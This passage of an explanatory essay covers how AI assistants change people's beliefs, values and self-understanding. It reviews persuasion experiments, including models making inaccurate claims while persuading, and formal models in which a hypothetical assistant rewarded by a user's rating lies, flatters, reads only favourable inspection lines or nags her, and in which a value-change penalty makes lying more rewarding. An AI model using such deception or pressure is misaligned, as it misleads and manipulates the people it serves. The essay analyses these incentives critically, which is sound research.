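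"Preference" in that conclusion is ambiguous, because these studies measure ratings or rankings, which depend on values, beliefs and self-estimate together. The older explanation is cognitive dissonance: people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good, so they come to like it less, which would probably be a value change. According to self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, so someone who picks the lamp may conclude that she must like lamps. That would change her self-estimate, and if she chose blind, the change would have no good reason behind it. The corrected experiments show that something in the person changed, but a larger spread fits both theories.

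### Loyalty or learning

Economists have tried to make a finer distinction with shopping data. Households tend to buy the brand they bought last time, which economists call inertia. Some inertia would appear even if no purchase affected later ones. Suppose half of all households buy brand A 90% of the time, the other half buy it 10% of the time, and each purchase is independent of the last. A gets half of all purchases, but households that bought A last time buy it again 82% of the time, because most of them prefer it.

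Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that the inertia in their data remained after they allowed flexibly for differences in taste between households, and that temporary tastes lasting several shopping trips didn't explain it either. They then compared three explanations: loyalty, where buying or using a brand makes a person like it more; search, where she doesn't bother to look into the other brands; and learning, where she is still finding out how good the brands are.

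If a sale tempts a household to buy brand B, loyalty could keep it buying B for a while after the price goes back up. Learning could do the same for a household that had never tried B, but it should do much less for one that has bought both brands for years. Dubé and colleagues found their data consistent with loyalty, but not with search or learning. They add that the distinction matters for pricing because each kind of inertia gives firms different incentives.

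If the result is correct, it is some evidence that ordinary behaviour can separate value change from both belief change and self-discovery, since a shopper could be learning about the brand or about her own taste. However, loyalty here means an extra attraction to whatever one bought last, which habit would produce as easily as affection. A learning model fitted the data well in Erdem and Keane's earlier study of detergent, so the answer may also depend on the product or the model.

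The result is less secure because the first recorded purchase in a shopping panel already depends on earlier purchases that nobody recorded. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common simple ways of handling this can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long panels. This problem concerns the size of that effect, or inertia, rather than its cause, but a study needs a good estimate of the inertia before it can compare explanations for it.

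The other complication is that search can be hard to rule out. In *The Asymmetric Information Model of State Dependence*, a buyer decides whether to look into the other brand before she compares the two. The model suggests testing for this with a change that affects both brands equally. If past buying has only changed what she likes, such a change shouldn't affect repeat purchases, because the difference between the brands stays the same. It can affect them if she lacks information, because it can change whether she looks into the other brand at all.

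### How much separation is possible?

Carroll and colleagues have doubts about full separation, based partly on Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof. But that proof also applies to the learned reward functions that a DR-MDP takes as given. Anyone who learns a reward function has already assumed something about how people choose. A further assumption, such as that people who trust an inspector will believe what the inspector reports, is of the same kind and often easier to defend.

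Merging loses information under their suggested method for learning θ. They would collect data from many people, group those in the same cognitive state, run reward learning on each group, and estimate from records how people move between states. This assumes that someone can observe each person's state. If the developers group people by their current restaurant ratings, all three Noras go into the group at +1, and the learner can't predict which of them an inspection will send to −1, which to −5 and which to −3. If the developers also group people by their responses to inspections, the three Noras end up in different groups.

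So the pessimism seems right about full separation but too strong about beliefs that somebody can check. Facts about kitchens, prices and water companies allow disclosure tests, and people's different reactions to the same verified fact are informative even if some variables remain unknown. It is much harder to learn whether a taste is new or newly discovered, and for a single person with no record of her past it may be impossible. The experiments that would help can also change what they are meant to measure. Weekly meals can give people the taste being studied, and a company that varied its recommendations to a million users to see which recommendations alter their values would alter some of those values in the process.

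## What studies of AI influence on people have measured

Researchers usually measure an AI system's influence by asking people the same question before and after they talk to it. Some questions ask whether something is true, which measures a belief, while others ask whether to support a policy or how much to give to charity, which measures a preference. A preference can change because the person's beliefs, values or self-estimate changed.

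### Conspiracy theories

The best-known early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), measured beliefs. Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the treatment group, the model then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to that person's own evidence. The control group talked to it about something unrelated, such as dogs and cats. Ratings fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second, or roughly a fifth of the starting level. Participants in the first study rated their theory again after ten days and after two months, and their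 ratings showed no significant rebound.

Those figures come from the original manuscript, about which the journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The correction that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 covers 2,044 people and still gives a reduction of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

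Participants' ratings of how likely a conspiracy theory was to be true can detect only belief change. If the model had persuaded someone that government secrecy matters less than she thought, she could still have rated the theory as likely to be true as before. Participants also seemed to respond to evidence. A fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true, and the few participants who named a real conspiracy didn't lower their ratings. Costello and colleagues asked how important the theory was to each person's view of the world, but they used the answers to compare participants. Even those who gave the highest importance rating lowered their belief by about 6 points.

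In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objects that the longings that drew people to the theories are still there. He may be right, since a belief can weaken while the longing behind it stays the same, and the study didn't measure the longings. But the weakening of belief counts against the stronger claim that such longings make people immune to evidence.

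In a study by ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about an antisemitic conspiracy theory they believed. Before and after, they rated their confidence in the theory and how favourably they saw various groups, including Jews. Comparing the changes in these ratings can help show whether someone's dislike of Jews rests on the theory. If it does, it should weaken as she gives up the theory. If it doesn't weaken, either it rests on other beliefs or she has come to dislike Jews regardless of what she believes about them.

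Other experiments test which parts of the dialogue produce the effect. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted in most of them. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Some talked to a chatbot and others read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information, a comparison that helps to show whether conversation has any effect beyond delivering facts.

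### Political opinions

Agreement with a policy is harder to interpret. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 issues. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the persuasive conditions moved it by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

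The results suggest that much of the persuasion came from changing people's beliefs. Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the study measured agreement with the policy, not belief in the claims. If a model arguing against a new road mentions the wood on its route, that counts as one claim whether it tells someone about the wood or reminds her that she cares about woods.

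Moral reframing was one of the less successful strategies and did worse than the basic instruction. It usually means arguing for a policy in terms of values the listener already has, rather than trying to change those values, so its poor result is not evidence that values are harder to change than beliefs.

If the new beliefs were false, the facts-first strategy misinformed people while persuading them. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods may not have helped persuade people, though, since telling a model to make up information led to more inaccurate claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

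In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four further experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

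People in these conversations could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned more from partners who made more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate, so their reports of learning don't show that their beliefs improved.

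Among the people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. We can't infer from this drop what the AI had originally changed, since people can forget facts as well as lose interest in a cause.

### Donations

In the last of these experiments, 2,888 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser or, in the control group, to an AI about something non-political. Each could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

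Because people gave up real money, this is better evidence of a changed preference than an opinion rating. But it is no better at showing what changed in the person. Someone might give 20 pence more because she now believes the money will do some good, because she cares more about children's hunger, or because the AI convinced her that she is generous.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about seven possible mechanisms, some of which correspond roughly to these explanations. They include information about what a donation achieves, emotional appeals and "identity labeling". Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven. The researchers had told the AI to concentrate on what donations achieve, yet the gap was larger for getting people to form concrete plans and for building up their commitment. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect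 a general feeling of having been convinced.

About four and a half months later, participants got another £1 and could donate again. By then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. This is evidence against a large and lasting change in how much people cared about the cause, but equally against a lasting change in what they believed about the charity.

### Moral judgements and value surveys

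Two smaller studies come closer to measuring values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

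When the AI argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts barely changed.

The written descriptions keep the main facts fixed, which makes this a better test of values than agreement with a policy. But the chatbot could still change beliefs about things the descriptions leave out, such as how much favouritism harms the manager's other staff. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, and high and low ratings tend to move that way on a second asking anyway, because some of them were extreme by chance. This drift could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The acts in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so the drift would mostly cancel out there. Teng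 and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The most direct check would be to compare each group of acts with neutral ones that started equally high or low.

The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders was also small and inconsistent. If people had really come to care more or less about these wrongs, one might expect them to want harsher or milder punishment too, although Teng and colleagues think punishment is a separate judgement.

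Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured 19 values with a standard questionnaire. Their 200 American participants wrote advice for people facing three real dilemmas and filled in a version of the questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, they either talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed text with AI-generated considerations. The researchers had told the models not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Even so, compared with those who read the text, those who talked to a model shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal values, mainly self-enhancement, and away from social ones. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference between the groups was close to zero.

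A shift that is gone by the next task is probably a change in what people had in mind, as when the photograph on the menu made someone forget about her health. Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish the values active in a judgement from a person's lasting priorities, which usually change over years. People also answer such a questionnaire from their self-estimate. If talking to Claude had helped someone realise that she had always been ambitious, her answers would have shifted in the same way, though that realisation would probably last beyond a single task. Because the comparison group read AI-generated text, the study measures what conversation adds to reading, not the total effect of AI.

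More direct methods may produce lasting shifts. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, with small to medium effects. They also cite a 30-minute intervention whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

### Coding real conversations

Experiments show what AI systems can do to people who agree to take part, while transcripts of ordinary use can show what the systems write outside a test. *Who's in Charge?*, the study with different standards for beliefs and values, lists patterns that call for a closer look at a conversation. The patterns concerning reality include invented statistics, uncritical support for conspiracy theories, and users building on the misinformation they receive. Those concerning value judgements include the AI giving confident moral verdicts where it could have helped the user clarify her own values, and telling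 her what she should prioritise.

These categories don't quite match beliefs and values as this field's models define them. One of the value patterns is judging the user's moral character with inappropriate confidence. If the AI tells Nora that she is selfish and she believes it, her self-estimate has changed, not her values. One of the reality patterns is failing to challenge a serious factual error, which may be a fault in an assistant but has no influence compared with an inaction policy, because the user would have kept her false belief anyway.

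A transcript also contains no measurement of the person's views before and after the conversation. A user who thanks the AI for a moral verdict may have held that view for years, and one who argues with it may change her mind a week later. In the 2026 political experiments, where the AI was trying to persuade, only 48% of the people who had opposed a stance supported it after the conversation, so counting each attempt as a conversion would have been wrong about half the time.

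### What is missing

| Study | People | Outcome | What could change it | Last follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues | 2,044 | Whether a theory is true | Beliefs | 2 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | Agreement with a policy | All three | 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 6,923 | Agreement with a policy, donations | All three | 4.5 to 10 months |
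| Teng and colleagues | 53 | How immoral an act is | Values, beliefs about unstated facts | 2 weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Importance of 19 values | Values, self-estimate, what people have in mind | One task later |

The two studies that come closest to measuring values have the fewest participants and the shortest follow-ups. None of the five studies measured beliefs, values and self-estimate separately in the same people, and none tested whether participants came to know themselves better. Testing that would require participants to make predictions about themselves that the researchers could check.

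Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which a chatbot changed how people saw themselves. In one, people came to describe their own personality as more like the chatbot's. In another, people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions without it. But these people may not have come to know themselves any better, just as Nora didn't when she was flattered into thinking that she loves opera. The findings also concern personality and confidence rather than what people value or enjoy.

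### An experiment that would separate them

Nora's choice between fish and lentils would suit such an experiment, because researchers can test the fish and serve both dishes. They would randomly assign people to five groups. One group would talk to the assistant under study, and another would talk to an AI about something unrelated. The other three would have conversations that are each meant to change only one thing. The first conversation would give only verified facts about the fish, the second would argue about how much the lives of fish should matter, and the third would ask people about meals they have enjoyed. These three groups would test the measurements. For example, if the argument about the lives of fish changes people's estimates of how likely the fish is to be safe, the conversation or the question is less specific than intended.

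The measurements would come in this order:

1. Choice. Each person chooses between fish and lentils at several prices, and the researchers carry out one of her choices at random.
2. Beliefs. She gives the probability that the fish will pass a laboratory test, and earns more the more accurate she is.
3. Self-estimate. She predicts how much she will enjoy each dish, from 0 to 10.
4. Values. She makes trade-offs with everything else fixed, such as "Both dishes are safe and you would enjoy them equally. How much cheaper would the fish have to be?"
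5. The conversation, followed by steps 1 to 4 again.
6. Disclosure. Everyone sees the laboratory result and chooses again.
7. The meal. Everyone eats both dishes and rates them.
8. Follow-up. The researchers repeat the questions after one month and after six.

The choice comes first because answering the other questions could affect it. The question about beliefs has to come before the laboratory result, and the predictions before the meal, because the result and the meal would each replace the answer the researchers want to measure. Rahman and colleagues point out that just asking people about their values can change those values. Half of each group should therefore skip the questions asked before the conversation, so that the researchers can see whether those questions made a difference.

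If the conversation changed only one thing, the averages should compare with those of the unrelated-topic group as follows:

| What changed | Probability that the fish is safe | Predicted enjoyment | Trade-offs | Choice after the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about the fish | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Self-estimate | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Concern for fish | Same | Same | Different | Different |

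The meal then shows whether a new self-estimate is accurate. Suppose the unrelated-topic group predicts an average enjoyment of 3 for the lentils and then rates them at 5. If another group predicts 5 and rates them at 5, the conversation improved that group's self-knowledge. If that group predicts 7 and rates them at 5, the conversation misled the group. If the group predicts 7 and rates them at 7, the conversation may have changed the group's tastes, which the trade-offs would miss because participants are told to assume equal enjoyment when making them. But people sometimes enjoy food more because they expect to, so the researchers should serve the lentils again at the follow-ups.

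The trade-offs are the weakest part. Someone who distrusts the fishmonger may not be able to assume the fish is safe when instructed to, in which case her answer will still reflect her beliefs. A change in the facts-only group's trade-offs would be some sign of this, since verified information about safety shouldn't affect trade-offs in which the fish is already safe.

Long follow-ups also need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, about the size Rahman and colleagues found, a simple comparison needs roughly 100 people per group. If only 15% of the shift remains after several months, as with the political opinions, it needs about 4,400 per group, or 22,000 in total. Adjusting for people's answers before the conversation would reduce this number. The 2025 political experiments were even larger, but their participants only had to type, and serving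 lunch to 22,000 people would cost far more. A practical version might ask everyone the questions but serve the meal to only a few hundred.

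## Which influence counts as manipulation under each model

The experiment with the fish and the lentils could show what an assistant had changed in people, but researchers would still have to decide whether it had manipulated anyone. Their decision depends partly on their model of a person, because they have to judge two influences the same way if the model represents them identically.

### Influence in a DR-MDP

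By the definition of Carroll and colleagues, a policy π influences the reward if the path of the reward parameter, ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …), has a different distribution under π than under the inaction policy:

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

The definition has no threshold, so even a tiny shift in the probability of one path counts as influence. A change in timing can count too. If Nora would have read on Friday that a kitchen fries less than it used to, but her assistant tells her on Monday, her θ takes a different path for four days. An assistant that blocks a fraudulent email also influences her, because she would otherwise have believed the email.

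Here are six ways an assistant could raise Nora's rating of the restaurant from −1 to +1. As before, she starts with a weight on health of w = 8, a probability of p = 0.25 that the food is healthy, and an estimated enjoyment of k = 3. Her rating is w(2p − 1) + k.

| Case | What the assistant does | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True information | Tells her, correctly, that the kitchen fries less than it used to | p rises to 0.375 |
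| Lie | Tells her the same thing when it isn't so | p rises to 0.375 |
| Selected truths | Reads her the good lines of an inspection report and leaves out the bad ones | p rises to 0.375 |
| Tasting | Sends her to a tasting, where she likes the food more than she expected | k rises to 5 |
| Flattery | Tells her that she has a rare palate for this cuisine, though her real enjoyment is still 3 | k rises to 5 |
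| Requested therapy | Helps her worry less about healthy eating, because she asked it to | w falls to 4 |

All six count as influence, as Nora's three earlier histories did, because θ would have stayed at the value for −1 under inaction. The definition does not distinguish the lie from the truth.

Carroll and colleagues use "influence" neutrally, and note that influencing people may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. But one of their eight objectives uses the definition as a constraint. It maximises real-time reward among the policies that leave the distribution of θ exactly as inaction would, so the assistant could not mention the frying or arrange the tasting. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under it is to do nothing. A milder objective allows influence but judges each step by the reward functions the person would have had without the system.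 The assistant could then send Nora to the tasting, but taking her to the restaurant afterwards would still score −1, however much she had come to look forward to it.

Inaction is also hard to define for a system that has to show people something. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise an earlier proposal that treated a change in preferences as natural if it would also have happened with random recommendations. Random videos can change people's preferences too. They also object that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and a comparison with a baseline can't show whether they do.

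### Protecting some parts of a person

With a factored model, a designer can protect some parts of a person and leave others open to influence. Suppose the assistant may not make a protected part develop differently than it would if the assistant did nothing. The last column of this table is a guess at common opinion.

| Case | Only values protected | Only beliefs protected | All parts protected | Would most people object? |
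| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True information | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | No |
| Lie | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Yes |
| Selected truths | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Often |
| Tasting | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | No |
| Flattery | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Yes |
| Requested therapy | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | No |

If the designer protects only Nora's values, the assistant can't make the one change she asked for, but it can lie to her and flatter her. Protecting only her beliefs stops the assistant from lying to her, but also from telling her the truth. Protecting everything gives the same verdicts as a DR-MDP, so the designer gains nothing by splitting the person into parts.

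Protecting only values also leaves a loophole. Suppose developers notice that an assistant has been talking users out of caring about their health. They keep rewarding it with the user's rating, but fine it λ points for every point by which it moves her weight on health:

score = w(2p − 1) + k − λ · |w − 8|

With p at 0.25, lowering w by one point raises Nora's rating by 0.5, so any λ above 0.5 stops the persuasion. If λ is 1, halving her weight on health scores 1 − 4 = −3, which is worse than the −1 for leaving her alone. But the assistant can still get +1 without a penalty by raising p to 0.375, and the score is the same whether it does this with news or with a lie. If it convinces her that the food is certainly healthy, it gets 11.

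The fine can even make lying more attractive. Each increase of 0.01 in p adds 0.16 to Nora's rating if w is 8, but only 0.08 if w is 4. So by preserving her concern for her health, the developers double what the assistant gains from deceiving her about it.

If the developers also fined changes in p, the assistant could still use flattery. If they fined changes in all three parts, it could still use influences that the model doesn't record, such as sending its suggestion when Nora is too hungry to think about her health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a medical example: some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if he says that 10% die. A patient could think survival equally likely in both cases, and care about it equally, but still choose differently.

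Scoring the visit by the facts and by Nora's real enjoyment would remove the reward for lies and flattery, but an assistant with another reason to mislead her could still do so.

### Protecting accuracy instead

A designer could also protect the accuracy of Nora's beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. The epistemic constraint in *Constructive Alignment*, under which the expected error of her beliefs must not rise, is a rule of this kind. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, where 1 means healthy and 0 unhealthy, raising p from 0.25 to 0.375 has these effects:

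| | Error at p = 0.25 | Error at p = 0.375 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The food is unhealthy | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| The food is healthy | 0.563 | 0.391 |

The same change in Nora's belief breaks the rule if the food is unhealthy and satisfies it if the food is healthy, whether or not the assistant told her the truth. If the kitchen does fry less but the food is still unhealthy, telling her about the frying breaks the rule because it makes her belief less accurate. If the food is healthy for some other reason, an invented story about frying satisfies the rule. In the first case, an honest assistant could often help by adding that the food is probably still unhealthy, but only if it knows that.

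Often nobody knows. If the designer herself thinks the food is healthy with probability q, the squared error she expects from Nora's belief p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Since q(1 − q) is the same whatever Nora believes, the designer expects an improvement exactly when Nora's belief moves closer to q. Here, q must be above 0.3125, the midpoint between 0.25 and 0.375. The rule therefore permits influence that brings people closer to the designer's opinion. Many people will object to this if the topic is an election, though few will if it is a kitchen.

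### A prosecutor who tells no lies

Even when a person's values stay the same and her beliefs become more accurate, someone may be steering her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides how to investigate, but he must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

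If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge convicts nobody. If he uses a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets more convictions with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge works out that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts all 60.

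Her values haven't changed, and her beliefs have become more accurate. Her expected squared error was 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 before the test. Afterwards it is 0.25 for the 60 defendants she convicts and 0 for the 40 she acquits, which averages 0.15. The average probability she gives to guilt is still 0.3, so someone looking for drift in her average belief would find none.

Yet her decisions are no better, so only the prosecutor has gained. Without the test, she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70.

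Whether the prosecutor satisfies Kanwal and Tran's epistemic constraint depends on the measure of error, as it did with the strict hygiene test at the clean kitchen. If we apply squared error to innocent defendants alone, the expected error rises from 0.09 to about 0.107, so he violates the constraint. With a logarithmic measure, the expected error falls from 0.357 to 0.297 for innocent defendants and from 1.204 to 0.693 for guilty ones, so he satisfies the constraint in both cases.

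An assistant that chose the inspections Nora hears about could do the same. She visits a restaurant if her rating is at least 0, which requires p to be at least 0.3125. With a suitable test, the assistant could get her to visit 0.25/0.3125 = 80% of the restaurants it proposes, though she knows that only 25% of them serve healthy food.

It is debatable whether this is manipulation. The judge knows how the prosecutor chose the test, so one could call him a shrewd advocate and blame the court for letting him choose it. His conduct looks worse if she doesn't know how he chose it and takes every incriminating result as proof. She then convicts 30 innocent people without doubting their guilt. Nora is in a similar position when she doesn't know that the assistant has left out the bad lines of the report.

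A stricter rule would compare the assistant with the most informative one possible. The prosecutor would fail this rule, because a perfect test reduces the error to 0. But any assistant that summarises a 40-page report in three lines would also fail, even though people often want such a summary.

### Manipulation through beliefs, desires or emotions

Most philosophers who define manipulation don't restrict it to one part of a person. In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters less for the choice.

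On this view, the lie and the flattery manipulate Nora. So does the selective reading, if the assistant is trying to make her overrate the kitchen. The true news, the tasting and the therapy don't. These verdicts fit common opinion better than those of any of the three rules about protected parts, because they depend on whether a mental state has become worse rather than on which one has changed.

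Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the manipulator's own ideals, while other philosophers use objective ones. Suppose an assistant gives Nora a false report about the kitchen that its developers believed. On Noggle's view nobody has manipulated her, even though her belief is false. The objective version needs a further explanation of why an innocent mistake isn't manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Noggle's view as the most influential account but argues that it fails.

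Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition isn't limited to one part of a person either, since an assistant could secretly change what Nora believes or play on her guilt.

Some manipulation hardly changes any of the three parts. Suppose the assistant messages Nora every ten minutes until she books a table just to make the messages stop. She has learned how persistent the assistant is, but her opinion of the food, her concern for her health and her estimate of her own tastes haven't changed. Many philosophers count pressure like this as manipulation, along with guilt trips and emotional blackmail, if it stops short of coercion.

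Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is choosing against one's own better judgement, as the man does when he drinks in the bar. That seems right for some people who give in to nagging, but Nora may have judged, correctly, that booking a table was the easiest way to get a quiet evening.

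Calling an influence manipulation also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, many people would say he did the right thing, though he should have used another method if he had one. A designer who forbids all manipulation therefore also forbids some influence that people would approve of.

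### Covertness, reason and intent

Which part changed doesn't settle whether the influence was manipulation, so a designer might look at how the assistant caused the change. The designer could test for covertness by telling Nora exactly what the assistant did. If she learns that it read her only the good lines, her rating will probably fall back to −1 or lower. If someone explains how the tasting or the therapy worked, her rating will probably stay at +1. This test is close to the philosopher Alan Strudler's suggestion that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works.

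The constant messages would pass this test, since Nora knows about them. Defenders of the covertness view have argued that the manipulator's intention is what has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags his parents for a phone isn't hiding his intention. They could also accept the result and say that someone who sees the pressure and gives in has been coerced or has acted for a bad reason. Ashton and Franklin think that open manipulation is possible. This disagreement matters for AI systems because, if manipulation has to be hidden, a company could make its product acceptable by describing its methods in a notice that users read and then forget.

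The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, but not the lie, because Nora reasons well from what the assistant told her. If we instead count every non-rational influence as manipulation, we include frightening pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview. Several philosophers therefore say that manipulation makes someone's reasoning worse without necessarily bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, for example, describes it as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons for acting.

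A factored model can make part of this precise. Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move Nora's beliefs and her self-estimate, so we can check whether the assistant led her to a different result. The judge passes this check, since she updates correctly on every report. But the model has no corresponding rule for how values ought to change, only a transition rule K that describes how they do. We can therefore use the check on what the assistant told Nora about the kitchen, but not on the man whose assistant got him to care more about a video game than about his job.

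Intent would separate the lie from an honest mistake, but a recommender trained on clicks may not intend anything. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence doesn't mention intentions, but it doesn't separate honest influence from dishonest influence either. An assistant rewarded according to Nora's rating has an incentive to lie to her, and also to give her true good news and arrange tastings she will enjoy.

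Michael Klenk's account offers a better substitute. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to her. This suggests comparing how an assistant behaves when the truth would raise Nora's rating with how it behaves when the truth would lower it. If it mentions 90% of the good inspection results and 20% of the bad ones, it seems to choose what to mention by how it will affect her. Developers could measure this without deciding whether the assistant has a mind, and they would be negligent if they didn't bother to. The test would still miss an assistant that mentioned everything but delivered the bad news when Nora was too busy to listen.

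### What people want their changes to be like

None of these tests takes into account Nora's own view of the influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that the ethics of changing preferences has to consider two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one disliked a television programme. A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's preferences form. Someone who would like to care less about money might be glad if this happened through volunteering, but not through subliminal messages.

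Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A system that served him small amounts until he acquired the taste would change a real preference. A rule protecting his values would forbid this, even though he wants the change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders should ask before showing something that will probably change the user, as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

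We can treat Nora's answers as a list L of pairs, each with a change and a method. Her list includes "worry less about healthy food, through therapy that I asked for", but not the same change through advertising. If she is wrong about a kitchen, she accepts being told the truth, but not being told a lie that happens to bring her belief closer to the truth. A DR-MDP has no component that directly represents such a list, but we could add it as a constraint on which changes the assistant may cause and how.

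Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a case where this would help. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If her doctor has since told her that she has recovered, the assistant should probably obey. But if the assistant had learned in training that soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well, her new request results from a method she would not have put on her list.

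Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a system could get around such a rule by changing the meta-preferences first. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could change them. One remedy is to let the list change only through methods already on it. That would stop an assistant from using advertising to make Alice tolerant of advertising. But it would also trap some people, such as a man who has joined a sect and whose list permits only changes that its leader approves. The assistant could never show him anything the leader has not approved, which is reward lock-in again.

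People also can't always judge a change in advance. Nora can say whether she wants to worry less about food, but before having a child she can't say much about how she wants parenthood to change her. One could instead ask what she would accept if she were well informed, calm and under no pressure, but Franklin and colleagues argue that these conditions express meta-preferences too. Some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, and they might not accept what they would decide when calm. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so the assistant shouldn't keep buying Nora opera tickets if she vaguely wishes she liked opera but hates it.

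### Calling a change of values self-discovery

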